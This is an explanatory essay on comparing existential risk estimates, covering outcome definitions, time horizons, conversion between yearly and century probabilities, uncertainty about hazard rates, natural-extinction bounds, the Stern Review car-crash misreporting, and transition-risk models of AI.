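# Time horizons and outcome definitions in comparisons of existential risk estimates

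## What a catastrophe probability states and what it leaves out

An existential risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to human extinction or another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's future. Philosophers, scientists, professional forecasters and AI researchers have published such estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. People often compare these estimates to decide which dangers deserve money and attention first.

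Five sets of estimates come up often. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives odds for each major danger over the next hundred years. A 2026 survey asked leading people in AI safety about the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, posted his estimate on X in September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reprints the post. Analysts of nuclear war usually give a chance per year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, collected forecasts from 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) charts the tournament's results by group.

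| Who | Danger | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI | 1 in 10 | next 100 years |
| AI safety leaders | AI | 25% (median) | before 2100 |
| Hubinger | AI | over 10% | next decade |
| Analysts of nuclear war | nuclear war | roughly 1% | each year |
| XPT | AI | 0.38% (superforecasters), 4.75% (existential risk specialists) | by 2100 |

These estimates cover different periods and outcomes, so they do not show that Hubinger agrees with Ord or that AI is ten times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers a century and counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including futures in which billions of people are still alive. Hubinger's covers ten years and counts only everyone's death, so it is much more pessimistic. It is also a lower bound, because he wrote "over". The nuclear figure is for war, which humanity could well survive, and the risk recurs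 every year. The XPT forecasters estimated only extinction, while the safety leaders' 25% includes outcomes with survivors.

### Five parts of a risk figure

To compare any two of these estimates, a reader needs to know each one's outcome, cause, period and conditions, and whose judgment it expresses. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give nearly the same list in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe. They accept that a single extinction probability can be informative if its time horizon, assumptions about how people deploy AI, evidence and endpoint are all clear. They add that estimates with different horizons, conditions or endpoints do not combine directly.

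Differing definitions of the outcome cause the most problems when comparing estimates. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some surveys count a population below 5,000 as extinction. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or other means. A global catastrophe is an event that exceeds a stated level of harm, most often the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

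It is tempting to picture these as nested boxes, with extinction inside existential catastrophe and existential catastrophe inside global catastrophe. The outer box leaks. Sienicki and Sienicki recognise three existential endpoints: extinction, a collapse of civilization that nobody can ever reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could reach the last of these by handing over one decision after another, with no disaster along the way. So the total has two terms:

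P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

C is a civilization-scale catastrophe, E is any of the three endpoints, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding the endpoints after it is 90%, the chance of reaching an endpoint through a catastrophe is 1%. A further 3% for the slow route brings the total to 4%. Neither the 1% nor the 3% can be worked out from the 10% alone.

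Some estimates cover a single danger, while others cover all dangers combined. A person's estimate of human extinction from all causes must be at least as high as their estimate of extinction from AI. A table that mixes the two without labels can make the risk from AI look small next to a total that already includes it.

The period seems the easiest part to get right, but people still misreport it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates his claim as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. Hubinger was writing in 2026, so the restatement shortens ten years to about four but keeps the 10%, which makes the claim far stronger. Estimates with a fixed end date also cover a shorter period the later they are made. "By 2100" meant 78 years to the XPT's forecasters and means 74 to anyone answering in 2026.

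*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including some based on the doomsday argument, which uses statistics to infer humanity's prospects from where people alive today stand in its history. One author uses the argument to estimate a chance below 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years, while another estimates a 20% chance that it fails to last the next century. Beard and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the version of the argument used and partly to whether the author assumes that risk stays constant or rises and falls over time.

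A conditional probability is the chance of an event given that something else is true, for instance that someone has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do nearly all human work). An unconditional probability also allows for the chance that AGI never arrives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported a conditional view from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. If people build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die." That outcome falls short of extinction, and he didn't say how likely the condition is. Converting a conditional probability into an unconditional one requires multiplying it by the chance that the condition comes true, then adding the risk from cases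 where it doesn't.

Catastrophe probabilities leave many conditions unstated. Beard and colleagues generally read the estimates in their review as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people keep working against each danger about as hard as they did when the estimator wrote. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and policy, though they acknowledge that economic growth may make global systems more fragile. Two people with the same views about AI could give different numbers if only one of them expects governments to heed the warnings.

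A probability estimate depends on both who made it and how they made it. Analysts of asteroids and supervolcanoes can start from how often such events have happened, but analysts of AI cannot. In Beard and colleagues' review, 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, rested at least partly on subjective opinion with no direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. A list that includes both AI and asteroids therefore mixes opinions with frequencies. Calculated estimates can also disagree widely. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

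With a group of people there is also the choice of statistic. Beard and colleagues warn that the median chance of superintelligence, combined with the median chance that superintelligence leads to extinction, can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by that route. Three imaginary experts show how badly this can go:

| | Chance of superintelligence | Chance of extinction if it comes | Product |
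|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert C | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. The median of the experts' overall estimates is 1.8%, and the mean is about 9%. All three figures are fair summaries of the same three experts' views, and a headline could report any of them.

### The September 2026 argument over p(doom)

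AI researchers call their risk estimates p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term was familiar in Silicon Valley by 2023 and reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his own figure. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, by Axios' count, and the journalists and bloggers who then explained p(doom) defined it in different ways.

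The clearest example is the range of 10% to 25% that nearly all of them attribute to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei's range under that heading. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, does the same, defining doom as the extermination of all humankind. Ronacher (2026), a programmer who found the range on Wikipedia, took it in *P(doom)* to be the chance of "something bad happening". In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, it is the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That might mean extinction, but it might also mean a dictatorship or a ruined economy, so someone could hold this view while giving extinction a 1% chance. None of these accounts gives a time period for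 the range.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He gave a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years and, in April 2024, a chance of more than 50% for "the existential threat". The larger number may cover more outcomes or a longer period, or it may be his private view before he allows for colleagues who disagree, but the two remarks don't show which.

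Some warnings are themselves ambiguous about which outcomes they cover. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from the AI researcher Samuel Marks and asked which outcomes are supposed to be *similarly* bad. A permanent loss of human control would count under most definitions of existential catastrophe, but a reader cannot tell whether Marks would also include a war that kills half the world and leaves the rest to rebuild.

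The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoided the problem by defining "x-risk", normally short for existential risk, at the outset as extinction by AI only. He argues that if mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives, a thousandth of a world population above eight billion. This calculation works because everyone dies in the outcome he chose. It could not be done for an outcome described only as going "really, really badly", because that phrase doesn't specify how many people die.

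Much of the criticism that month was about evidence instead. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, because nobody has measured anything, and she sees no gain in averaging many hunches into one. That objection could apply even to a perfectly specified figure. But the event and the period have to be specified first. If two people's numbers refer to different events over different periods, they have not yet disagreed about anything, so no evidence could show which of them is right.

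In October, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, went back to two rules from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting: tie the forecast to an objective measure, and set a deadline. Harford notes that waiting for the deadline is a poor way to test a forecast of human extinction. He points to the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project with Tetlock's involvement in which AI systems do the forecasting. Its smallest disasters cost a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and its largest kill a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and perhaps learn something from them about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. If that last figure uses the same death toll, as Harford's account suggests, then the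 two 2050 figures share an outcome, date and forecaster, and one can be divided by the other. AI then accounts for at most about three-fifths of the catastrophe risk these forecasters see by 2050. Machine forecasts of this kind may not deserve belief, but it is at least clear what they claim.

### How collectors of estimates have dealt with it

Beard and colleagues defined existential risk broadly in their review, including human extinction, the collapse of civilization, and any major catastrophe commonly associated with the two. They studied methods for estimating how likely a threat is, but not how severe it would be. They observe that the probability alone would be enough if every study covered only extinction. Many of the studies use a lower threshold of severity, and some do not specify one.

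In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to the review, Baum (2020) objected that the probability of a global catastrophe cannot be quantified without accounting for its severity. Baum has the stronger argument when the aim is to compare estimates, because "the chance of a pandemic" cannot be given a number until someone specifies how many deaths make a pandemic.

Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) collects every quantitative estimate he could find in one public spreadsheet, including many from Beard and colleagues' appendix. Aird had noticed that most people interested in the subject seemed to know only one set of numbers, from an informal 2008 survey of researchers that, according to that appendix, had 13 participants. He expected Ord's figures to take their place, and hoped the spreadsheet would stop readers from anchoring on a single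 source. One of his reasons for distrusting the estimates is that it is often hard to tell what they are estimates of. When a commenter asked for more comparable forecasts, Aird agreed, but thought people might first have to be clearer about what they are predicting.

A reader sent Aird a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler from a book on the doomsday argument. The remark could be taken to mean a greater than 50% chance that humanity is wiped out this century. Tipler had given no number, so Aird added the remark as a quotation and left the estimate column blank.

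His slideshow *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates* criticizes such collections more bluntly. People aggregate quite different things, such as figures with different time horizons, extinction together with collapse and global catastrophe, or a state's detonation of one nuclear weapon together with a nuclear war that kills a million people. They give weak sources the same weight as strong ones, and they use only arithmetic means. The slides propose extrapolating from existing estimates to get many estimates of a few standard quantities, such as the yearly chance of any nuclear conflict, with every assumption stated explicitly.

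Aird then asks his audience whether this sort of extrapolation is sensible. That depends on whether the time period or the outcome has to change. Changing the period requires a few lines of arithmetic and an assumption about how the risk is spread over the years, but changing the outcome requires evidence about how often a disaster of one size grows into a larger one, and there is no record of this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

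## Converting between yearly, by-date and per-century probabilities

Some estimators give the chance of a catastrophe per year. Others give the chance between now and a stated year such as 2100 (a by-date probability), or over the 100 years from a stated start (a per-century probability). Converting between these forms requires an assumption about how the risk is distributed over the years. Most people assume the same risk every year because it simplifies the arithmetic. This constant-hazard conversion works well for asteroids but badly for transition risks, which arise from passing from one situation to another, such as the arrival of very capable AI.

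### Compounding a constant risk

The survival probability, S(T), is the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time T. It starts at 100% and can only fall. How fast it falls depends on the hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% in the fiftieth year therefore applies only if there was no catastrophe in the first forty-nine. If the rate was also 1% in each of those years, the survival probability after forty-nine years is 61%, and the fiftieth year reduces it by 1% of that 61%.

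Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p in every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through two is (1 − p)², and so on. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in T years is therefore

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

Nothing about a catastrophe makes the year a natural unit, so it is useful to have a version that doesn't depend on it. Cut the T years into n short steps. Each step carries a chance of hT/n, and the chance of getting through them all is (1 − hT/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function. So

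S(T) = exp(−hT) and P(T) = 1 − exp(−hT)

The yearly and continuous formulas agree exactly when h = −ln(1 − p). A yearly chance p of 1% gives h = 1.005%, and for risks of that size or smaller p and h are interchangeable.

At 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% after about 69 years and 63% after a century. Multiplying 1% by 100 would wrongly give 100% for the century.

Multiplying a yearly probability by the number of years overstates the total risk because it counts some worlds more than once. A world that suffers a catastrophe in year 10 and would have suffered another in year 60 is counted twice. The error is small when catastrophes are rare, because few worlds would have had two.

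| Chance per year | Multiplied by 100 | Compounded over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.995% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 20% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 39% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 2% | 200% | 87% |

The exponential formula expands to hT − (hT)²/2 plus smaller terms, so when hT is small, multiplying h by T overstates the probability by a fraction of about hT/2. If the product is 10%, for example, it is about 5% too high, and the true probability is about 9.5%. Below about 10%, plain multiplication is good enough for any estimate in this field, since nobody knows these risks to within 5% of their value.

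The same holds for division. A 10% risk over 100 years corresponds to 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or 0.105% a year, and dividing by 100 gives 0.1%. To go straight from a probability P₁ over T₁ years to a probability P₂ over T₂ years, use

P₂ = 1 − (1 − P₁)^(T₂/T₁)

Ten percent over 100 years becomes 1 − 0.9^0.74, or 7.5%, over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100.

### Which mismatches matter

Comparing a "by 2100" figure directly with a "per century" figure introduces a small error. A century is 1.35 times as long as the 74 years left until 2100, so under a constant hazard rate the per-century figure is at most 35% higher, and less than that for large risks. For example, a 20% risk by 2100 corresponds to a 26% risk over a full century. The groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament differed by more than a factor of ten on AI risk, so this adjustment rarely matters. It will matter more as 2100 gets closer,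 and by 2060 the per-century figure will be up to 2.5 times as high as the "by 2100" figure.

Mixing yearly with century figures is much worse. For a small risk the two differ by a factor of nearly 100, and even at 1% a year they differ by 63. Take Ord's one in ten for AI over the next hundred years and the nuclear analysts' roughly 1% a year for nuclear war. Read down a column, they make AI look ten times as likely to bring disaster. Over a century, though, the nuclear figure compounds to 63% against AI's 10%, and per year it is 1% against 0.105%. The order reverses. (The two figures still count different outcomes, of course.)

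By those conversions, the war is about nine and a half times as likely per year but only about six times as likely per century. The ratio falls because no probability can exceed 100%, and the larger one's growth slows sooner as it nears that limit. Over a thousand years both approach certainty and the ratio approaches one. The ratio of the hazard rates is 9.5 whatever the period, so anyone saying how many times as great one danger is as another should compare hazard rates, or give the period if they compare probabilities.

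A constant rate can also stand in for a changing one. If the hazard rate varies from year to year, the chance of catastrophe over a period depends only on the sum of the yearly rates, so using their average for every year gives the same total. For example, *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) combines the doomsday argument with a projection of future births. Its forecast for the 21st century is close to a constant 0.2% a year, which compounds to about 18% over the hundred years. The average is reliable only for the period it covers. Applying 0.2% a year to a thousand years would give 86%, but the forecast becomes less reliable further out because birth rates could change a great deal.

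Researchers sometimes assume a constant rate for only part of the period. To derive a yearly figure from the tournament's forecasts, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at zero until an assumed starting date and holds it constant afterwards. The yearly figure therefore depends on the starting date as well as the forecasts.

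### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far assume that the yearly probability p is known, but for nuclear war it is uncertain. When a forecaster gives a 1% chance of nuclear war next year, that figure is an average over the yearly risks the forecaster considers possible, not a measured frequency. Compounding it over a century as if it were the known yearly risk gives a result that is too high.

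Compounding an average yearly probability overstates the risk over a century when the yearly rate is constant but uncertain. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the yearly chance of nuclear war is constant, but gives even odds that it is 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance of war next year is the mean of the two, 1%, which compounds to 63% over a century. But the century risk is 9.5% if the true rate is 0.1% and 85% if it is 1.9%, so the forecaster's actual century risk is the mean of those, 47%.

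The gap arises because the forecaster would learn from each year without a war. Fifty years without a war are 95% likely at the low rate and 38% likely at the high one, so a forecaster who started with even odds between the two rates would end the period favouring the low rate by about five to two. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of war in the following year would therefore fall.

| Years without war | Chance that the rate is 0.1% | Estimated chance of war in the next year |
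|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 61% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 71% | 0.62% |
| 100 | 86% | 0.35% |

The true rate never changes in this example, and the forecaster only learns more about what it is. But a forecast for the whole century has to allow for that learning in advance. Compounding 1% a hundred times assumes that the forecaster will still estimate 1% in year 100, after ninety-nine years of peace. Keeping the same estimate makes sense for a coin known to be fair, even after ninety-nine heads in a row, but not for a guess about international politics.

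When a constant yearly rate is uncertain, compounding its mean always overstates the century risk, because a rate below the mean raises the chance of survival by more than a rate equally far above the mean lowers it. The error is small over short periods. In the example, the ten-year risk is 9.2% with the uncertainty and 9.6% without it.

How far the century risk falls below 63% depends on how unsure the forecaster is about the true yearly rate. Someone certain that the rate is 1% should give 63% for the century. At the other extreme, someone might think there's a 1% chance that war is bound to come within the year and a 99% chance that it can never happen. They would give 1% for both next year and the century, because a year without war would show that it can never happen. A 1% forecast for next year is therefore compatible with any century figure from 1% to 63%, even assuming the true rate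 is constant.

The long-run risk also can't exceed the chance that the world is vulnerable at all. If there is a 50% chance that deterrence makes nuclear war impossible and a 50% chance that the risk is 2% a year, next year's risk is again 1%. The risk is 43% over a century and about 50% over a thousand years, whereas compounding 1% a year over a thousand years gives more than 99.99%. Uncertainty about the yearly risk has an even larger effect on expected waiting times. At a known 1% a year, the average wait for a war is 100 years. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average wait is 526 years, mostly because the wait at 0.1% averages 1,000 years.

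A forecaster with nothing to go on but a quiet record can still get an estimate out of it. The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession: after T trials without an event, the chance of one in the next trial is 1/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that for events spread over time the answer depends on what counts as a trial. After a decade without an earthquake, someone who treats the decade as one trial gets a one in three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Someone who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 48%. Cutting time ever more finely, the answer settles at 50%, and in general the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is

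1 / (1 + t/T)

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, a span of 81 years as of 2026. The formula gives a 1.2% chance of another use in the coming year, close to nuclear analysts' estimates, and a 55% chance within a century. Treating the 1.2% as a known yearly probability and compounding it over the century gives 71%.

Sevilla and Erdil explain that the rule amounts to adding one imaginary event to the record, so it exaggerates the risk when the record is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. For any four-year-old technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe, it gives a 96% chance of one in the next hundred years, regardless of how dangerous the technology is.

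Several replies to the case against compounding limit it but don't refute it. One is that the correction becomes negligible when the evidence covers much more time than the forecast. Someone with many thousands of years of data on a natural hazard learns almost nothing from another quiet century, and can safely compound the yearly rate. Compounding is a problem only when the forecast covers about as much time as the evidence, or more, as with a forecast of nuclear war over a century.

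A more damaging reply is that the correction still assumes the rate is constant, even though it no longer assumes that anyone knows the rate. Over long periods the rate will change, since more countries may acquire nuclear weapons, treaties lapse, and early-warning systems change. Decades without a catastrophe under one set of conditions are weaker evidence about the risk under the next, and if the danger is growing, the risk over a century could be above 63%. A forecaster who expects some changes to raise the risk and others to lower it may still end up near the compounded figure, though for different reasons.

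The absence of a nuclear war so far is also weak evidence for a yearly risk of 0.1% rather than 1%. The chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without one would be 92% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher. The record therefore favours the lower rate by only about two to one, and a few serious near misses could cancel that. It is strong evidence against 5% a year, at which the chance would be under 2%. A forecaster who says 1% today has presumably already taken these years into account, so lowering the estimate because of them would count the same evidence twice. Only future years without a nuclear war should lower it.

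Converting a century figure to a yearly rate causes the opposite error. At a constant hazard rate, the 47% in the example becomes 0.64% a year, though the forecaster believes the risk for next year is 1%. The standard conversion therefore understates the near-term risk expected by any forecaster who is unsure about the rate. It is also hard to know which figure the forecaster thought about first. Many century estimates may be yearly hunches that somebody has compounded, in which case the published number is already too high and converting it back returns the original hunch.

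All these methods give nearly the same answer when the risk over a century is below about 10% and nobody thinks the rate could be many times higher. For nuclear war at 1% a year, they give results from about 45% to 70% over a century. A result of 63% assumes a known, constant rate, and a table that lists it should include that assumption.

### Natural extinction, where a constant rate fits

A constant rate is a fair description when the cause of the catastrophes isn't changing, or changes slowly compared with the forecast period. Asteroid impacts, for example, don't become more frequent toward the end of a century. The strongest use of the assumption is in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which studies how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes of any kind, including unidentified ones.

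There are no past human extinctions to count, so the natural extinction rate can instead be bounded using the length of time humanity has lasted. If the yearly hazard rate from natural causes is h, the chance of surviving T years is exp(−hT). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, which makes lower rates likely but leaves some room for doubt. If humanity is dated from a Moroccan fossil about 315,000 years old, the one-in-a-million bound falls to 1 in 22,800 a year. If it is dated from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the one-in-ten bound falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

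These yearly risks are small enough that multiplying them by 100 closely approximates the risk over a century. The probability of extinction from natural causes over a century is almost certainly below 0.7% and probably below 0.12%. Based on the longest record, it is probably below 0.012%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues justify the constant rate with the fossil record of other species, where extinctions over time fit the exponential curve well. If the rate varied, the same calculation would still bound its average over the 200,000 years. Their argument does require that natural risks today are no higher than they were for most of that time. Technology, a large population and a wide geographical range have probably reduced many of those risks.

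Humanity's long record of survival might not be evidence of low extinction risk, because only a species that survived could be here to examine its record. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that studies its own past will find a long one, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort the bound by adding to the model the moment when a species becomes able to study its own record. When that moment comes by chance at a constant rate, the near-certain bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even if the moment normally takes billions of years to arrive. This is because the few species that reached science in a very dangerous world would be the ones that got there fast, so their histories would be short, unlike humanity's.

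The bound fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because the record would then carry no information. The three researchers find such a fixed timetable implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Mammal species go extinct at rates of up to about 1.8 per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted for more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes erupt more often. One study estimates one large eruption every 17,000 years, which is close to the near-certain bound. But eruptions of this size probably don't threaten extinction, since human communities in South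 Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

The physics paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* gives a similar upper bound of about once in a billion years on extinction from cosmic causes. From that it derives a limit of one in a trillion a year on the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the world, provided that nature produces equivalent collisions more often than the machines do. In one of its calculations, the hazard rate rises with the cube of time. This calculation assumes that a fatal bubble can form at any point in space and spread, so the region from which one could have reached Earth grows as the universe ages. The survival probability is then exp(−(t/τ)⁴), where τ sets the timescale. In a universe about 14 billion years old, however, the hazard rate rises by only around two parts in a hundred million over the next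 century, so anyone converting a yearly figure to a century one can treat it as constant.

None of this applies to dangers that people have created. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which is too short a time to rule out much. The calculation that gives an upper bound of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural causes gives 2.8% a year for anything that began in 1945, which compounds to 94% a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, even his lower figure would put the risk in 1962 at more than four times the near-certain bound on yearly natural risk from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

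### The Stern Review and the car-crash comparison

In 2016 news outlets around the world reported a yearly extinction figure with correct arithmetic but misrepresented what it meant. The figure came from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Economists who weigh present costs against future benefits have to decide how much benefits in the distant future should count. The review gave future people nearly full weight, deducting 0.1% a year for the possibility that they will never exist. A benefit a century away then counts for about 90% of the same benefit today. The 0.1% was a necessary assumption in the model, and nobody had estimated it from evidence about asteroids, wars or anything else.

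Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) used the number to show that extinction deserves attention. Most of the team worked at the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. The main text said that the Stern Review had "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year", which was defensible, though misleading. But a full-page pull quote called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was right, an ordinary person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The fullest account of what followed is *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a specialist's reply to a journalist who had asked about the affair.

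The comparison is arithmetically valid. An extinction event kills everyone, so a person's yearly chance of dying in one equals the yearly chance that it happens. An American's chance of dying in a car crash is 1 in 9,395 a year, or 0.0106%. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction is more than nine times that, so the claim of "over five times" was cautious.

On April 29 *The Atlantic* published an article by Robinson Meyer built around the comparison. As the story spread, the assumption came to be presented as an estimate of the risk from specific dangers. HughPickens.com wrote in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, that the report's publisher estimates the risk of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war at 0.1% a year. The Stern figure was not specific to those two dangers. The post also gave the risk per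 century as 9.5%, which is 0.1% a year compounded over 100 years.

Geier's *Fortune* article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (2016) compared that 9.5% risk over a century with an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, 1 in 120. The article gave this as 1.2%, but it is 0.8%. The two periods also differ, but this matters little because 0.1% a year over a lifetime of about 78 years still comes to 7.5%. The serious error, which Geier inherited, was presenting the 0.1% as the Stern Review's actual estimate of the annual risk.

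A critic on Tumblr then traced the number to its source and pointed out that Stern had never offered it as an empirical estimate. The Global Priorities Project responded with a page of errata that linked to the critique and accepted its main point. According to *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the two sides agreed on how the distortion had happened but disagreed on whether it was deliberate. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, a short item for the bioethics site BioEdge, was harsher, describing the Oxford experts as "eating humble pie" within days. *The Atlantic* rewrote its article and added a note explaining that the original had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate. The note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" a year, which is ten times too high. *Fortune*'s article still had no correction in April 2026.

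Results from models are also often reported without their assumptions. In 2004 Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a program called FluAid, which gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. News reports presented this range as the CDC's prediction of deaths from bird flu.

The bound on natural extinction would have immediately shown that the figure was suspect. At 0.1% a year, the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 10^87. The figure could be right only if nearly all of the risk came from recent, human-made dangers, and it would have to be justified by evidence about those dangers. The withdrawal did not show that the comparison with car crashes was false. For an American to be five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a crash, the extinction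 risk must be about 0.053% a year, or 5.2% a century. Some people who study these risks would put it that high and others far lower, and the Stern Review does not help in choosing between these estimates.

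## Why AI risk may not be spread evenly over the years

A constant yearly rate suits a danger whose cause stays in place from year to year. Many people who worry about AI instead expect the danger to be small until machines overtake human ability, very high around that time, and small again afterwards if humanity survives. If they are right, a yearly rate calculated from a century estimate is too low for the high-risk years and too high for most of the others.

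### State risk and transition risk

The distinction behind this pattern is between state risks, which come from being in a vulnerable situation, and step risks, which come from moving from one situation to another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Ord took it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, where he calls step risks "transition risks".

State risk builds up with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a particular size hitting Earth. Unless someone can deflect it, a strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk, since every year they exist brings some chance of war.

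A transition risk does not grow just because time passes. Suppose humanity will build superintelligence exactly once and has a 10% chance of ruining itself when it does. If nobody builds it for fifty years, there is no risk from superintelligence during those years, and the 10% chance remains afterward.

This affects policy as well as how risk is calculated. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book, summarized its advice as dealing with state risks as fast as possible and with transition risks as sustainably as possible. The EA Forum entry is more cautious and states that a transition gives no general reason to hurry or delay. Ord compared humanity's position to walking along a narrow ledge. He thinks people can't simply back away from the drop, because they have to reach the other end.

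*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a cumulative AI risk that jumps when the first superintelligence appears and then levels off. It levels off because either the catastrophe has happened or a superintelligence that does what people want is powerful enough to remove the remaining dangers. The second possibility is a strong assumption, and most objections to this view dispute it.

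### The chance of catastrophe by a given year

For a pure transition risk, the chance of catastrophe by year T is the product of two numbers:

P(T) = c × F(T)

Here F(T) is the chance that the transition has happened by T, and c is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. As the years pass, F rises towards 100%, or towards something lower if the transition may never happen. The risk therefore rises towards c and can't go above it, whereas under a constant hazard rate it would keep rising towards 100%.

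Suppose that, at the end of 2026, a forecaster puts c at 10% and gives a 50% chance that the transition happens by the end of 2035, 75% by 2050 and 95% by 2100.

| By the end of | Chance that the transition has happened | Risk in the transition model | Risk at a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 2050 | 75% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 2100 | 95% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The last column uses the constant rate that produces 9.5% by 2100, which is about 0.135% a year. Someone who saw only the 9.5% and made the usual assumption of a constant rate would put the risk by 2035 at about a quarter of the forecaster's estimate, because the forecaster places more than half of the 74-year risk in the first nine years.

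The opposite error, extending a near-term rate over a century, is larger. A 5% risk by 2035 is 0.57% a year, which compounds to 43% over a hundred years, although the forecaster thinks the risk can never exceed 10%. The error grows as the date of the transition becomes more certain. If everyone knew that the transition would come in 2030, the hazard rate would be 10% in that year and zero in every other. Extending the 2030 rate over a century would then imply that humanity was almost sure to perish.

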